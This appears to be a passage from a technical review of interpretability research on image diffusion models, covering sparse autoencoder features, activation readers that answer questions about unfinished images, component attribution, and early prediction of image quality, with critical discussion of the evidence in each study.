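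Three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to one another, so the concepts they represent interfere. Larger layers have room for many more directions that are nearly at right angles. A space of $d$ dimensions contains at least $e^{d\epsilon^2/8}$ unit vectors whose dot products with one another are at most $\epsilon$. For a layer of 1,280 numbers and $\epsilon = 0.3$, that is about 1.8 million directions. Interference stays manageable as long as only a few concepts are active at any one position.

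### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

An SAE tries to recover such directions by learning to rebuild activations from a few features at a time. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, used this version:

$$s = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{act}})\big), \qquad h' = W_{\text{dec}}\, s + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Here $h$ is the activation at one position, $s$ lists the strength of every feature, and $h'$ is the reconstruction. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and the $b$ terms are learned constants. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU then removes any negative scores. Training minimizes the reconstruction loss $\lVert h - h' \rVert^2$. Older SAEs add a penalty on the total strength of the features instead of fixing $k$.

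In the two-neuron example, let the encoder take the dot product of the activation with each direction, and leave out the constants. For (−1.2, −1.6), the scores are −1.2 for tower, −1.6 for sea and

$$(-1.2)(-0.6) + (-1.6)(-0.8) = 0.72 + 1.28 = 2$$

for fog. With $k = 1$, only fog remains, and twice its direction rebuilds the activation exactly.

A tower in fog is harder. With both concepts at strength 1, the activation is (0.4, −0.8), and the scores are 0.4 for tower, −0.8 for sea and 0.4 for fog. With $k = 2$, the SAE selects the right two features but gives each less than half its true strength. Different encoder weights could correct this pair but would get other pairs wrong.

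Training can also leave many features "dead", meaning they never activate. Surkov and colleagues added a second loss term that trains the dead features to reconstruct whatever the active ones missed, and none were dead at the end of training.

### Features in SDXL Turbo

Surkov and colleagues studied SDXL Turbo, a distilled version of SDXL that can make a picture in a single denoising step. Of its 11 transformer blocks with cross-attention, they chose the four whose removal changed the picture most. They generated pictures from 1.5 million captions and recorded each block's output minus its input at every position of a 16×16 grid, which gave 384 million training vectors per block. Their main SAEs had 5,120 features, four times the number of dimensions in each vector.

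The same SAE processes every position, so each feature has a heat map that shows where it is active. To steer with a feature, the researchers add its direction $f$ to the block's update $\Delta D$ at chosen positions $(i, j)$:

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + A_{ij}\, f,$$

where $A_{ij}$ sets the strength. One feature, for example, puts a tiger's coat on whatever part of the picture the user marks.

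Surkov and colleagues tested whether features are specific by using CLIP to measure the similarity of pictures that strongly activated the same feature. For comparison, random pairs scored 0.57 and pictures from the same prompt scored 0.89.

| Block | Apparent role | Similarity, SAE features | Similarity, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 (encoder half) | Composition | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| mid.0 (bottleneck) | Unclear | 0.70 | 0.67 |
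| up.0.0 (decoder half) | Local details | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| up.0.1 (decoder half) | Colour, texture and style | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The features are consistently more specific than neurons, though only slightly at the bottleneck. In the composition block, they also outperform principal component analysis, a much older way of finding directions, which reached 0.66 at best. Users of the model already knew the roles of the composition and style blocks from removing or altering whole blocks, but the SAEs added detail about what each block contributes.

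The features also worked in SDXL Turbo's four-step mode and in the original SDXL over 25 steps, without further training. SDXL Turbo is distilled from SDXL, so this shows that the features survive distillation but doesn't show that unrelated models share them. In SDXL with classifier-free guidance, adding a feature to both the prediction with the prompt and the one without it had little effect, because guidance amplifies the difference between the two and a change made to both cancels out. Adding the feature to the prediction with the prompt and subtracting it from the other worked best.

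### RIEBench

Surkov and colleagues also built a benchmark, RIEBench, to measure how precisely features control a picture. It uses pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same prompt with a pig:

1. The model generates both pictures from the same starting noise.
2. A segmentation model outlines the pig and the bunny.
3. The researchers rank features by how much more active they are inside the pig's outline than inside the bunny's.
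4. They run the bunny prompt again, adding the top pig features and subtracting the top bunny features.
5. They measure how well the new picture matches the pig prompt and how far it has moved from the original picture.

A good method matches the new prompt closely while changing little else. Across 296 pairs and nine kinds of edit, SAE features did better than neurons and plain activation steering in every category except deleting objects. Deleted objects often reappeared elsewhere in the picture.

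The features from up.0.1 mattered most for colour, material, background and style, and those from up.0.0 mattered most for the other edits. The composition block, down.2.1, contributed little, although it had a strong effect in the researchers' own experiments. This may be because both prompts in the benchmark share the same noise and most of their words, so their images already have similar compositions.

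### The layout at the first denoising step

A one-step model can't show how concepts develop during denoising. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, therefore studied Stable Diffusion v1.4 over 50 steps. They trained separate SAEs for three blocks at the first, middle and last steps, using 200,000 captions.

They then tested whether the features active at a given step predict where objects will appear. They gave each feature a list of the objects that tended to occur where it was active. For a new picture, they looked up the active features at each position and compared the objects listed for those features with each noun in the prompt, using a standard measure of word similarity. The positions that matched "church", for example, formed a predicted outline of the church.

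At the first step, before the model had removed any noise, the outlines predicted from the bottleneck overlapped the real objects with an average IoU of about 0.26, even though the clean-image estimate showed nothing recognizable at that point. Accuracy levelled off by the middle step.

An IoU of 0.26 is modest. In Tang and colleagues' test of attention maps, marking the whole picture scored about 0.21, though on different pictures. Interventions give stronger evidence. Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine each of ten objects to a chosen quarter of the picture by strengthening its features there and weakening them elsewhere. They also added features for a cartoon look, a beach scene and a painting across the whole picture.

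| Stage of denoising | Object in the chosen quarter | Closer to the target style or scene | Change to the picture (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

Chance for the quarters is 25%, so this method could control layout only early on. Style edits worked best in the middle stage. Early ones rearranged the picture without giving it the intended style, and late ones changed only fine texture. The style percentages count any increase in CLIP similarity as a success, which is a generous standard. Even in the middle stage, the average similarity rose only from 0.199 to 0.220.

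The results for different stages aren't directly comparable because the edits used different strengths. The strength setting was 4,000 for the early layout edits, 400 for the middle edits, and 1,000 for the late ones. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that early edits need more strength because the U-Net's skip connections carry information around the edited block. The middle edits already caused visible distortions at 400, so a higher setting probably wouldn't have moved the objects cleanly. The general pattern also agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that late edits couldn't move objects.

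### Features in FLUX and in photographs

SAEs needed some changes to work on large diffusion transformers. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained them on the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1 Schnell, mainly at layer 18. Most of the variation in FLUX's activations lies along a few dozen directions, so an SAE trained in the ordinary way mostly represented that small part of the space, and over 99% of its features were dead. Rescaling the activations so that every direction varied equally reduced the share of dead features to below 30%.

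Steering worked only when the prompt already suited the feature. A feature for anime style affected images generated from the prompt "A cartoon" but not from "A person". Shabalin and colleagues suggest that a feature in a later layer has little effect if the earlier layers haven't built a related image. An anime feature may therefore control how a cartoon looks but be unable to turn a photograph into a cartoon.

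SAEs can also show how layers differ in the detail they represent. *Revelio* (Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, 2025) passed real photographs through diffusion models with an empty prompt and averaged each layer's activations over the picture before training an SAE on them. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, features at the bottleneck grouped pets by pose and position, such as dogs seen from the side, while features from the second decoder stage grouped them by breed.

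Kim and colleagues measured this by taking the ten pictures that most strongly activated each feature and calculating the standard deviation of their class labels. This is an odd measure for breeds, because they are numbered arbitrarily. Ten random pictures from 37 equally common breeds would score about 10, and the four layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored between 8.6 and 9.9. The layers differed much more on Caltech-101, a dataset of everyday objects, where the bottleneck scored 9.4 and the second decoder stage 21.3. The overall shape of an object may be enough to identify it in that dataset.

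A separate test with labels supports the result for breeds. A small classifier identified the breed 88.6% of the time from the second decoder stage and 70.0% from the bottleneck. This is stronger evidence than the SAE's scores, but the researchers had to choose the property in advance.

### Following a feature through the denoising steps

The same layer runs at every step, first on an image of nearly pure noise and later on one that is almost finished, so an SAE trained at one step may fit another badly. Training a separate SAE for each step avoids this but makes features hard to follow across steps, since feature 500 at one step needn't correspond to feature 500 at the next. For their style edits, Tinaz and colleagues matched features across steps by the similarity of their object names. Poor matches may partly explain why early style edits failed.

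Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, used one SAE per layer for all steps of PixArt-α and adjusted its input to suit the noise level:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x \cdot (1 + \text{scale}_t) + \text{shift}_t.$$

The scale and shift start from those the diffusion transformer uses at step $t$. Compared with a plain SAE, this gave slightly better reconstructions on held-out data, lowering the mean squared error from 0.0123 to 0.0102 and raising the cosine similarity with the original from 0.935 to 0.944. The reconstructions are accurate partly because the SAE can use so many features. The paper gives a sparsity of 5%, which for its largest dictionary of 73,728 features would mean almost 3,700 active at once, whereas Surkov and colleagues used at most 160.

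Huang and colleagues chose each concept first, collected about 1,000 pictures that contained it, and then looked for matching features in the SAE. They found features for "near", "far", "shadow" and parts of an eagle, such as the beak. This shows that the SAE can represent these concepts, but doesn't test whether someone without a list would have discovered them.

Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, instead trained an SAE on whole sequences of activations, so that each feature covers the entire run. The difficulty is that consecutive activations are very similar. If a horizon appears at the second recorded step and stays, an SAE trained on the raw sequence has to describe it again at every later step. Their method, ReSAE, first predicts each activation from the previous one and keeps only the part that the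 prediction misses:

$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\, a_{i-1} + b_i).$$

The SAE learns from the first activation and these remainders. The horizon now appears mainly at the step where it enters. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, 64% of ReSAE's features had at least three fifths of their effect, by the paper's measure, at a single transition between recorded steps, compared with 4% for an SAE trained on raw sequences.

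Yeung and colleagues tested whether the features show when something changes. They took 290 prompt pairs from RIEBench, switched prompts at one of four known points, and tried to identify that point from the timing of the five features that changed most. They were right in 60% of cases with ReSAE and 25% with the ordinary sequence SAE, which is no better than guessing.

ReSAE explained less of the variance in the original activations than the ordinary sequence SAE did (47% against 58%). When a trained classifier could use all the features, separate SAEs for each step also located the switch better than ReSAE (63% against 45%), because each of their features belongs to one step by design. ReSAE's advantage is that researchers can follow one feature through the whole run. Yeung and colleagues leave open what ReSAE's features mean and whether they affect the image.

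### How much do the features leave out?

How accurately the features rebuild the model's activations depends on how many features the researchers allow. A complete list of the model's concepts should rebuild them almost perfectly. The table shows the percentage of variance explained in SDXL Turbo.

| Features in the SAE | Active at once | down.2.1 | mid.0 | up.0.0 | up.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
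| 640 | 5 | 56.0 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 50.3 |
| 5,120 | 5 | 67.8 | 50.8 | 57.2 | 59.5 |
| 640 | 20 | 69.9 | 60.0 | 60.9 | 66.7 |
| 5,120 | 20 | 78.8 | 66.5 | 70.6 | 74.2 |

Explained variance rises with both numbers, and the table gives no reason to treat either 640 or 5,120 as the true number of concepts. Tinaz and colleagues' SAEs explained between 36% and 78% of the variance. The unexplained variance might be unimportant noise, or it might contain concepts that the SAEs failed to find. When steering, both groups avoided losing this variance by adding feature directions to the original activations instead of replacing the activations with reconstructions. This makes steering work better, but it means that successful steering doesn't test whether the features are complete.

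High explained variance doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the true features in its data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. The SAEs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered fewer than a tenth of the features.

Some features may exist only because of the training rule. Tinaz and colleagues found features that were active only in a corner or along an edge, whatever the picture showed. TopK allows the SAE a fixed number of features at every position, and they suggest that when the SAE can't find enough meaningful ones, it uses these to reduce the remaining error. The features may instead represent something real in the network, the position signals that Loos and Linhardt found in Stable Diffusion. Surkov and colleagues also found such signals in SDXL Turbo, where a linear probe could identify an activation's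 position more than 95% of the time.

### Would another training run find the same features?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the language model Llama 3 8B from different random starting weights. Only 30% of the features in an SAE with 131,000 features appeared again in a second run. SAEs with TopK, the rule that most of the image studies use, were more sensitive to the starting weights than an older type. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of the features a model truly uses.

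The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that frequent and clearly meaningful features tend to reappear across training runs, while rare ones vary much more, so SAEs may be less reliable for finding rare behaviours. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers a less pessimistic explanation: runs that produce different individual features can still produce sets of features that span the same larger subspace. If so, groups of features would be safer to interpret than individual ones.

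*Archetypal SAE* (2025) also found this instability in image-recognition models and proposed reducing it by tying the features closely to the training data. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) argues that much of the resulting stability comes from giving every run the same starting features, and from using a measure that counts features as similar when they all lie near the average of the data.

There is less evidence for image generators. Yeung and colleagues trained only one model per variant, which they list as a limitation. Until researchers repeat such studies with several seeds, it is safest to read a claim like "SDXL Turbo has a feature for brooches" as a claim about one particular SAE.

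### Names and chosen examples

A feature is a direction that someone still has to name. Researchers usually do this by looking at the pictures that activate it most strongly, but these can mislead, because a feature that looks like "dogs" in its ten best pictures may also respond weakly to many other things. Papers also tend to show their clearest examples. Surkov and colleagues partly guarded against this by showing the first and last few features in each SAE, which are a fair sample because the features are in random order.

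The researchers had GPT-4o name the composition block's features from pictures in which their activation ranged from none to very strong. Names included "Luxury kitchen interiors and designs" and "Yarn and Knitting Textiles". To test them, the researchers generated pictures from the 100 captions closest to each name. On average, the feature was active somewhere in 60% of these pictures, compared with 6% of random ones. The names are clearly informative, but the feature was inactive in the other 40% of the caption-based pictures, perhaps partly because the image model didn't always follow the caption. For the other three blocks, GPT-4o's descriptions weren't good enough to use.

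Tinaz and colleagues object that names written by language models can reflect the models' biases and mistakes, and that each name rests on only a few dozen pictures. They instead ran object detectors on 40,000 pictures, and gave a feature an object's name only if its heat map overlapped the object with an IoU above 0.5. This is more systematic, but it partly brings back the need to name concepts in advance, because a feature can only be named after an object the detectors can already recognize. To pick features for styles such as "cartoon", the researchers also had to look at the pictures themselves.

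A convincing name doesn't show that a feature is meaningful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a language-model SAE whose encoder stayed at random values throughout training. About 30% of its features still scored above 0.7 on an automatic test of how well their descriptions predicted their activity. Across four kinds of evaluation, SAEs with random parts did about as well as fully trained ones.

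Naming a feature well doesn't guarantee that it can be used to control the picture. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matched text descriptions to the pictures that activate each feature in diffusion transformers, then steered with the retrieved features. Choosing features contrastively changed the target region more effectively than direct matching did, but didn't consistently leave the rest of the picture unchanged. These results use the best steering strength for each case, so choosing the strength in advance would probably give worse results.

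### Do simpler methods do as well?

In RIEBench, the plain steering method adds the difference between the pig's activations and the bunny's. It needs no SAE, and Surkov and colleagues call it "highly effective". As they transferred more features at full strength, the SAE's results approached those of plain steering, apart from reconstruction errors. For a known edit, then, the SAE's main advantage is that a user can transfer only some parts of the difference.

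Shabalin and colleagues compared SAEs with ITDA on FLUX. ITDA builds its dictionary without the usual training, by adding recorded activations that the existing dictionary reconstructs badly. This takes minutes, and the resulting features scored about as well as the SAE's on automatic naming. Both did better than most neurons. When the researchers looked at the pictures, however, they found a difference that the automatic score did not reflect. ITDA's features mostly represented colours, textures and regions, while the SAE's represented objects such as hats and faces.

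The part of the model an SAE is trained on also affects which concepts it can find. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) trained one on Stable Diffusion's text encoder and used its features to steer images. Such features can separate concepts in the prompt, but they can't reveal choices the prompt leaves open, because the text encoder's output doesn't depend on the noise that determines those choices. An SAE trained on the image network can reveal them. DiffLens, for example, found a pose feature there that a probe for gender alone would have missed.

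The most useful missing controls are to repeat a study with ten different seeds, and again with parts of the SAE fixed at random values. This would show which of the published features depend on the image model and which on the SAE. It would take only days, since Tinaz and colleagues trained each SAE in about an hour or less on one graphics card.

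## Do activations tell more than the unfinished image does?

Someone has to name each feature that a sparse autoencoder finds and choose each probe's labels in advance. Yamamoto and colleagues tried to avoid both steps by training a language model to take an image generator's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. A researcher could then ask what the person in an unfinished image will be wearing, without first building a probe for clothing.

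A tool that reads activations is worth using only if it provides information that is hard to get from the clean-image estimate, the preview that anyone can decode at the same step.

### How the reader works

Researchers first built such readers for language models. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, for example, used one to uncover a secret word that a language model had been trained to hint at but never state.

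Image generators pose an extra problem because their activations are so large. A language model would be slow to process all 1,024 image tokens from one block of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Yamamoto and colleagues therefore compress them:

1. They arrange the tokens' vectors in their original 32×32 grid and shorten each one from 1,536 numbers to 768.
2. Two convolutional stages shrink the grid to 16×16 and then to 8×8, which leaves 64 vectors.
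3. A linear layer expands each vector to 4,096 numbers, the length of the token vectors in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.
4. Llama receives the question with 64 placeholder tokens in front of it, and the compressed vectors take the place of the placeholders.

At its narrowest point, this leaves 49,152 numbers, one thirty-second of the original 1.6 million. Before inserting a compressed vector $g_i$, the researchers rescale it to the length of the placeholder's own vector $v_i$, so that it has a size Llama is used to:

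$$\tilde{v}_i = \frac{\lVert v_i \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\, g_i.$$

For training, they generated one picture from each of 500,000 prompts. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, then wrote about five question-answer pairs per picture, or 2,499,010 in total. Two of the five are about facts in the prompt. For "A person repairs a bicycle beside an apartment stairwell", one question is what the person is repairing. The other three are about details the prompt leaves open, such as the colour of the letter in a picture made from the prompt "capital letter a".

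Some questions are easy to guess, so GPT-5.6 Luna also tried to answer many of the questions without seeing the prompt or picture. If it guessed correctly and was confident enough, the researchers discarded the pair. They were stricter with questions about the prompt, discarding 76,155 of those pairs and 12,623 pairs about implicit choices.

Yamamoto and colleagues trained a separate reader for each of steps 6, 13 and 21. They trained the compression module and a low-rank adapter, a small set of weights added to Llama, and kept Llama's original weights fixed. Each reader took about nine days to train on one graphics card, and they didn't repeat the training with other random seeds.

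### Activations against the preview

The test used 1,000 new prompts, with 3,000 questions of each kind. For comparison, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a vision-language model of similar size, answered the same questions from the decoded clean-image estimate. In two controls, the activation reader received no activations or activations shuffled between questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at step 6 of 28, as judged by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

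| What the model received | Facts in the prompt | Implicit choices |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 12.2 | 35.9 |
| Shuffled activations | 22.2 | 37.5 |
| Clean-image estimate (vision-language model) | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Activations | 55.3 | 66.6 |

The activation reader also did best at steps 13 and 21, though its lead was largest early on. Its accuracy on facts in the prompt stayed about the same across steps, while its accuracy on implicit choices tended to rise.

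The question-only scores measure how well a trained reader can do by guessing. For implicit choices, the vision-language model scored only about 8 percentage points above this baseline, while the activation reader scored 31 points above it.

GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the questions and reference answers and also judged the answers in the main results, so it might have favoured a reader that had learned its style. As a check, Gemini repeated the evaluation at step 6. The two judges agreed on more than 90% of the activation reader's answers, so favouritism is unlikely to explain such a large gap. However, both judges used the same reference answers, and no people checked the judgments.

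### Was the comparison fair?

With a deterministic sampler, chance plays no part after the starting noise. The noisy latent $z_t$, the prompt $c$ and the model's weights $\theta$ then determine both the finished image $x$ and the current activations $a_t$:

$$x = F_\theta(z_t, t, c), \qquad a_t = f_\theta(z_t, t, c).$$

The activations are computed from the latent, prompt and weights, so they can't add any information to them. Someone who has all three at step 6 can run the remaining 22 steps and look at the result. The clean-image estimate alone loses detail because it averages over many possible pictures. The activations may preserve some of that detail in a form that is easier to use than the noisy latent.

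How easily the information in activations can be used depends on the model that reads them. The one here is far more complex than a linear probe, with nearly 200 million trained weights on top of an 8-billion-parameter language model, so it may be partly predicting the finished image itself.

The main comparison also gave the activation reader two advantages. One was that the activations contain information from the prompt, which the vision-language model didn't see. In a supplementary test, Yamamoto and colleagues gave the prompt to the vision-language model along with the preview, and to an ordinary Llama model without an image. Both answered about 80–90% of the questions about facts in the prompt. The activation reader still beat both on implicit choices at every step, so access to the prompt doesn't explain its lead there.

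The activation reader's other advantage was its training on about 2.5 million similar questions about pictures from the same generator, while Yamamoto and colleagues describe no fine-tuning of the vision-language model. Fine-tuning could help that model with blurred previews, which look quite unlike ordinary photographs. The 2023 depth comparison had a similar imbalance. A trained reader can also learn what the generator usually draws. If Stable Diffusion usually draws lighthouses in white, for example, a reader that recognizes a lighthouse in the activations can answer "white" without detecting the tower's colour. The question-only control doesn't rule this out, since without activations the reader may be unable to tell that the picture shows a lighthouse.

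In language models, descriptions of activations may reveal no more than the input text does. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two methods that turn a language model's activations into text. As a baseline, they used an ordinary model that received the original input text and the question but no activations. Averaged over six kinds of factual question, the baseline scored 0.64 with Llama 3.1, the same as the better of the two methods, and 0.68 against 0.61 with Ministral. When the model reading the activations knew facts that the model under study didn't, its answers often reflected its own knowledge.

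A fairer control for the image study would be a vision-language model trained on the same questions and given the prompt and the clean-image estimates from the same step. A better control would pass the noisy latent and the clean latent estimate through the same kind of compression module into the same Llama model, along with the prompt. It would then differ from the activation-reading model mainly in not receiving activations. Another model, trained on only the prompt and the question, would show how much of the performance comes from learning what the generator usually produces.

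Researchers could also test this without new training by generating several pictures from each prompt and swapping the activations between them. Yamamoto and colleagues generated one picture per prompt, so their shuffling changed the subject as well as the details. If accuracy on implicit choices also fell after swaps within the same prompt, the reader would have to be using information about the particular picture.

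### What becomes readable early and late

Yamamoto and colleagues sorted the questions into 12 categories to see which implicit choices become readable first. Between steps 6 and 21, accuracy improved least for the arrangement of objects, lighting and weather, the presence of objects, and viewpoint, which suggests that these were readable early. It improved much more for textures, exact object identities, clothing and hair, and colours. Accuracy for colour and material improved mainly between steps 6 and 13, and for the number of objects mainly between steps 13 and 21.

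This broadly fits the evidence that layout forms early. The result for object presence is less informative, because GPT-5.6 Luna was told to avoid questions about absent things in all but 3% of generations. If the test questions followed the same rule, "yes" would usually be the right answer whatever the activations contained.

An attribute that can be read only late in denoising may still have been determined earlier. Yamamoto and colleagues note that accuracy can be low because the information is absent or because the reader can't extract it. Sammani and colleagues found that a new prompt could change colour only early in denoising, so the colour may become hard to change before this reader can identify it reliably.

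Each reader was less accurate at steps further from the one it was trained on. A different reader produced the scores at each of the three main steps, so small differences in score between steps could also be due to chance in training.

### Steering through the reader's answers

A reader could answer correctly from cues that have no effect on the finished picture. To test for this, Yamamoto and colleagues calculated how small changes to the image generator would affect the reader's answer, then trained a low-rank adapter on the generator to make a desired answer more likely. For pencil sketches, one question was "What medium is the image made in?", with "Pencil" as the desired answer and "Photography" as the undesired one.

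If $\ell(a)$ is the average log-probability per token that the reader gives to answer $a$, the training loss for one question is

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + e^{-(\ell(a^+) - \ell(a^-))}\right),$$

where $a^+$ is the desired answer and $a^-$ the undesired one. The loss falls as the desired answer becomes more likely than the other. A second term keeps the reader's answers to general questions, such as what the main subject is, close to what they were before.

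The researchers trained one adapter for each of eight attributes, using activations from step 6. They compared this method with two others. One followed the same procedure but used the vision-language model and the preview instead of activations. The other was Concept Sliders, an existing method that trains an adapter from contrasting phrases. Any method can add an attribute by changing the whole scene, so they compared success rates under limits on the average change to the picture, measured by DreamSim, a perceptual distance.

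| Largest average change allowed | Activation reader | Vision-language model | Concept Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.406 | 0.164 | 0.168 |
| 0.4 | 0.676 | 0.273 | 0.566 |
| 0.5 | 0.812 | 0.312 | 0.758 |

At the tightest limit, the activation reader did best on seven of the eight attributes. The exception was a minimal composition with a plain background, where it succeeded for 31% of pictures, compared with 44% for Concept Sliders. At the loosest limit, its overall lead over Concept Sliders was less than two standard errors, with 32 test prompts per attribute.

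The tightest limit may also have put Concept Sliders at a disadvantage, because the researchers tried only four strengths for it and six for the other methods. For pencil sketches, none of the four raised the success rate within the limit, but a strength in between might have. The researchers also chose the strengths on the same 32 prompts they used for the final scores, which probably makes all the success rates somewhat too high.

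The results do show that the reader responds to something that affects the picture, since they come from a separate model's judgments of the finished images. Ding's attempts to change viewpoint, by contrast, changed a probe's prediction but not the viewpoint in the image. The vision-language model's poor results could mean that the preview lacks the necessary information, or that a model trained on clear images gives poor guidance from a blurred one.

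### Finding the components behind an attribute

The same approach can help find the parts of the generator that control an attribute. Yamamoto and colleagues considered 1,375 components, including attention heads and feed-forward layers. Activation patching would take a separate run for each component, so they estimated all the effects from gradients, a method called attribution patching.

Suppose two prompts differ only in asking for a red door or a blue door, and both runs start from the same noise. Let $w_c^{\text{red}}$ and $w_c^{\text{blue}}$ be the outputs of component $c$ in the two runs, and let $M$ be the log-probability that the reader gives to the answer "red door" minus the one it gives to "blue door". The component's score is

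$$S_c = \left\langle w_c^{\text{red}} - w_c^{\text{blue}},\ \overline{\frac{\partial M}{\partial w_c}} \right\rangle,$$

where the bar means an average over 32 points on the way from one run's inputs to the other's. A component gets a high score if its output differs between the runs in a way that pushes the reader's answer towards "red door".

To check these estimates, the researchers replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring components at all 28 steps with those from the other run. A swap counted as successful if the picture took on the other run's attribute without breaking down into noise or fragments. The table shows the success rate over five attributes, with 16 pairs of prompts for each.

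| How the components were chosen | 4 swapped | 8 swapped | 16 swapped | 32 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation reader | 0.562 | 0.650 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Vision-language model and preview | 0.325 | 0.388 | 0.588 | 0.600 |
| At random | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.125 |

Four of the 1,375 components were enough to change the attribute more than half the time. However, with four components, about four-fifths of the advantage over the vision-language model came from two attributes, rendering style and whether the subject was wet. For the main subject, both methods succeeded half the time.

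Some high-scoring components matter for pictures in general, such as the feed-forward layer in the first block, which scored highly for every attribute at every step. To look for more specific effects, the researchers trained steering adapters on only eight components at a time. Across four attributes, steering succeeded for 34% of pictures with the top components for the target attribute, 17% with the top components for a different attribute and 8% with random components. The method therefore finds components that matter more for one attribute than for another, but adjusting eight of them usually wasn't enough to steer the picture.

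The scores also suggest that the prompt's direct influence fades. The share that came through attention to text tokens fell as denoising went on, perhaps because the partly finished image already contained the necessary information. These results all come from one version of Stable Diffusion.

### Predicting whether a picture will be good

People often generate several pictures from one prompt and keep the best. If activations could show early which pictures will turn out badly, people could stop generating those. Two methods from 2026 try to predict the score that the finished picture will get from ImageReward, a model trained to predict human preferences between images.

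*Diffusion Probe* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines cross-attention maps after 5 of 25 denoising steps. The researchers noticed that the map for a word often stays scattered when the model is about to leave out or distort that object. In one example, the early map for the building blocks in a playroom was scattered, and the blocks never appeared in the image. The researchers trained a small convolutional network on maps from 15,000 prompts to predict the final image's ImageReward score.

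On new prompts, the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.73 for SDXL, 0.76 for FLUX.1-dev and 0.69 for Qwen-Image. (A value of 1 means that both scores put the pictures in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.) After a single step, the correlation was only about 0.5. Self-attention gave worse predictions than cross-attention (0.61 versus 0.76). Zaleska and colleagues found the opposite for implicit choices, but ImageReward partly measures how well a picture matches its prompt, which cross-attention is more directly related to.

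These correlations probably overstate how well the method works in practice, because Cui and colleagues chose test pictures that covered a wide range of quality, and candidates for the same prompt usually differ less in quality. When the method chose among ten candidates, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 on SDXL, but only from 1.02 to 1.06 on FLUX. It took 43 seconds, instead of the 147 needed to finish all ten.

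Guo, Wei and Jing report much stronger results in *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* for Probe-Select, which reads one block's activations 20% of the way through denoising. They trained it on five pictures for each of 100,000 captions, to rank the pictures and to match its internal representation to the caption. Its correlation with ImageReward was 0.99 on all four models they tested.

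BLIP-ITM automatically measures whether a picture matches its text. Its scores for the clean-image estimate had a correlation of about 0.52 with its scores for the finished picture, compared with 0.98 for Probe-Select's predictions. As in the language-reader study, only the method that read activations had been trained for this task.

A high overall correlation may not help much with choosing between candidates, which means ranking pictures from the same prompt. Some prompts are easier than others, so a probe could predict many scores from the prompt alone. Consistent with this, the correlation with ImageReward on FLUX fell from 0.99 to 0.66 without the part of the training that matched activations to captions.

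The selection results are also hard to reconcile, because choosing from more candidates should give better results. On FLUX, choosing one of five candidates raised the average ImageReward score from 0.92 to 1.79. Another experiment in the same paper had a similar average without selection, 0.95, but choosing one of ten raised it only to about 1.36, and choosing one of 100 to about 1.45.

In *Unlocking Few-Step Diffusion for Faithful Previews*, Jia, Liu and Wang (2026) tested both probes against the simple alternative of quickly generating a rough version of the whole picture and scoring that. Few-step pictures normally differ a lot from the full version, so Jia and colleagues trained low-rank adapters to make a four-step run of FLUX.1-dev reproduce the picture that 28 steps give from the same prompt and noise. They then used each method to choose one of eight candidates for each of 512 prompts.

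| Method of choosing | Average ImageReward score | Passes through the image network |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.948 | 28 |
| Probe-Select | 0.944 | 70 |
| Diffusion Probe | 0.973 | 70 |
| Previews from an existing fast version of FLUX | 1.033 | 60 |
| Previews with the trained adapters | 1.142 | 60 |
| Finish all eight and keep the best | 1.364 | 224 |

The trained previews achieved 47% of the improvement from finishing all eight pictures. Diffusion Probe achieved 6%, and Probe-Select was no better than a random choice. Even a perfect choice among eight gave only 1.364, so the earlier figure of 1.79 from five candidates looks doubtful, although the two studies used different settings.

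Jia and colleagues were comparing the probes with their own method, and the probes may not have performed as well as they could. They trained their version of Probe-Select on 35,332 scored pictures, compared with about 450,000 in the original study, and had to adapt the inputs for Diffusion Probe. But previews from the existing fast version of FLUX, which needed no further training, still led to better choices than either probe.

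These previews would also be a harder test for the language reader. A four-step preview takes fewer passes through the network than reaching step 6, so a vision-language model could look at a rough finished picture before the activations from step 6 exist. Jia and colleagues didn't test Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but their adapters also brought three-step pictures closer to the full versions on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. Previews may be the better method for someone who only wants to know how a picture will turn out. Identifying the components that control an attribute would still require access to the network's internal computation.

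## What can be learned without the training data?

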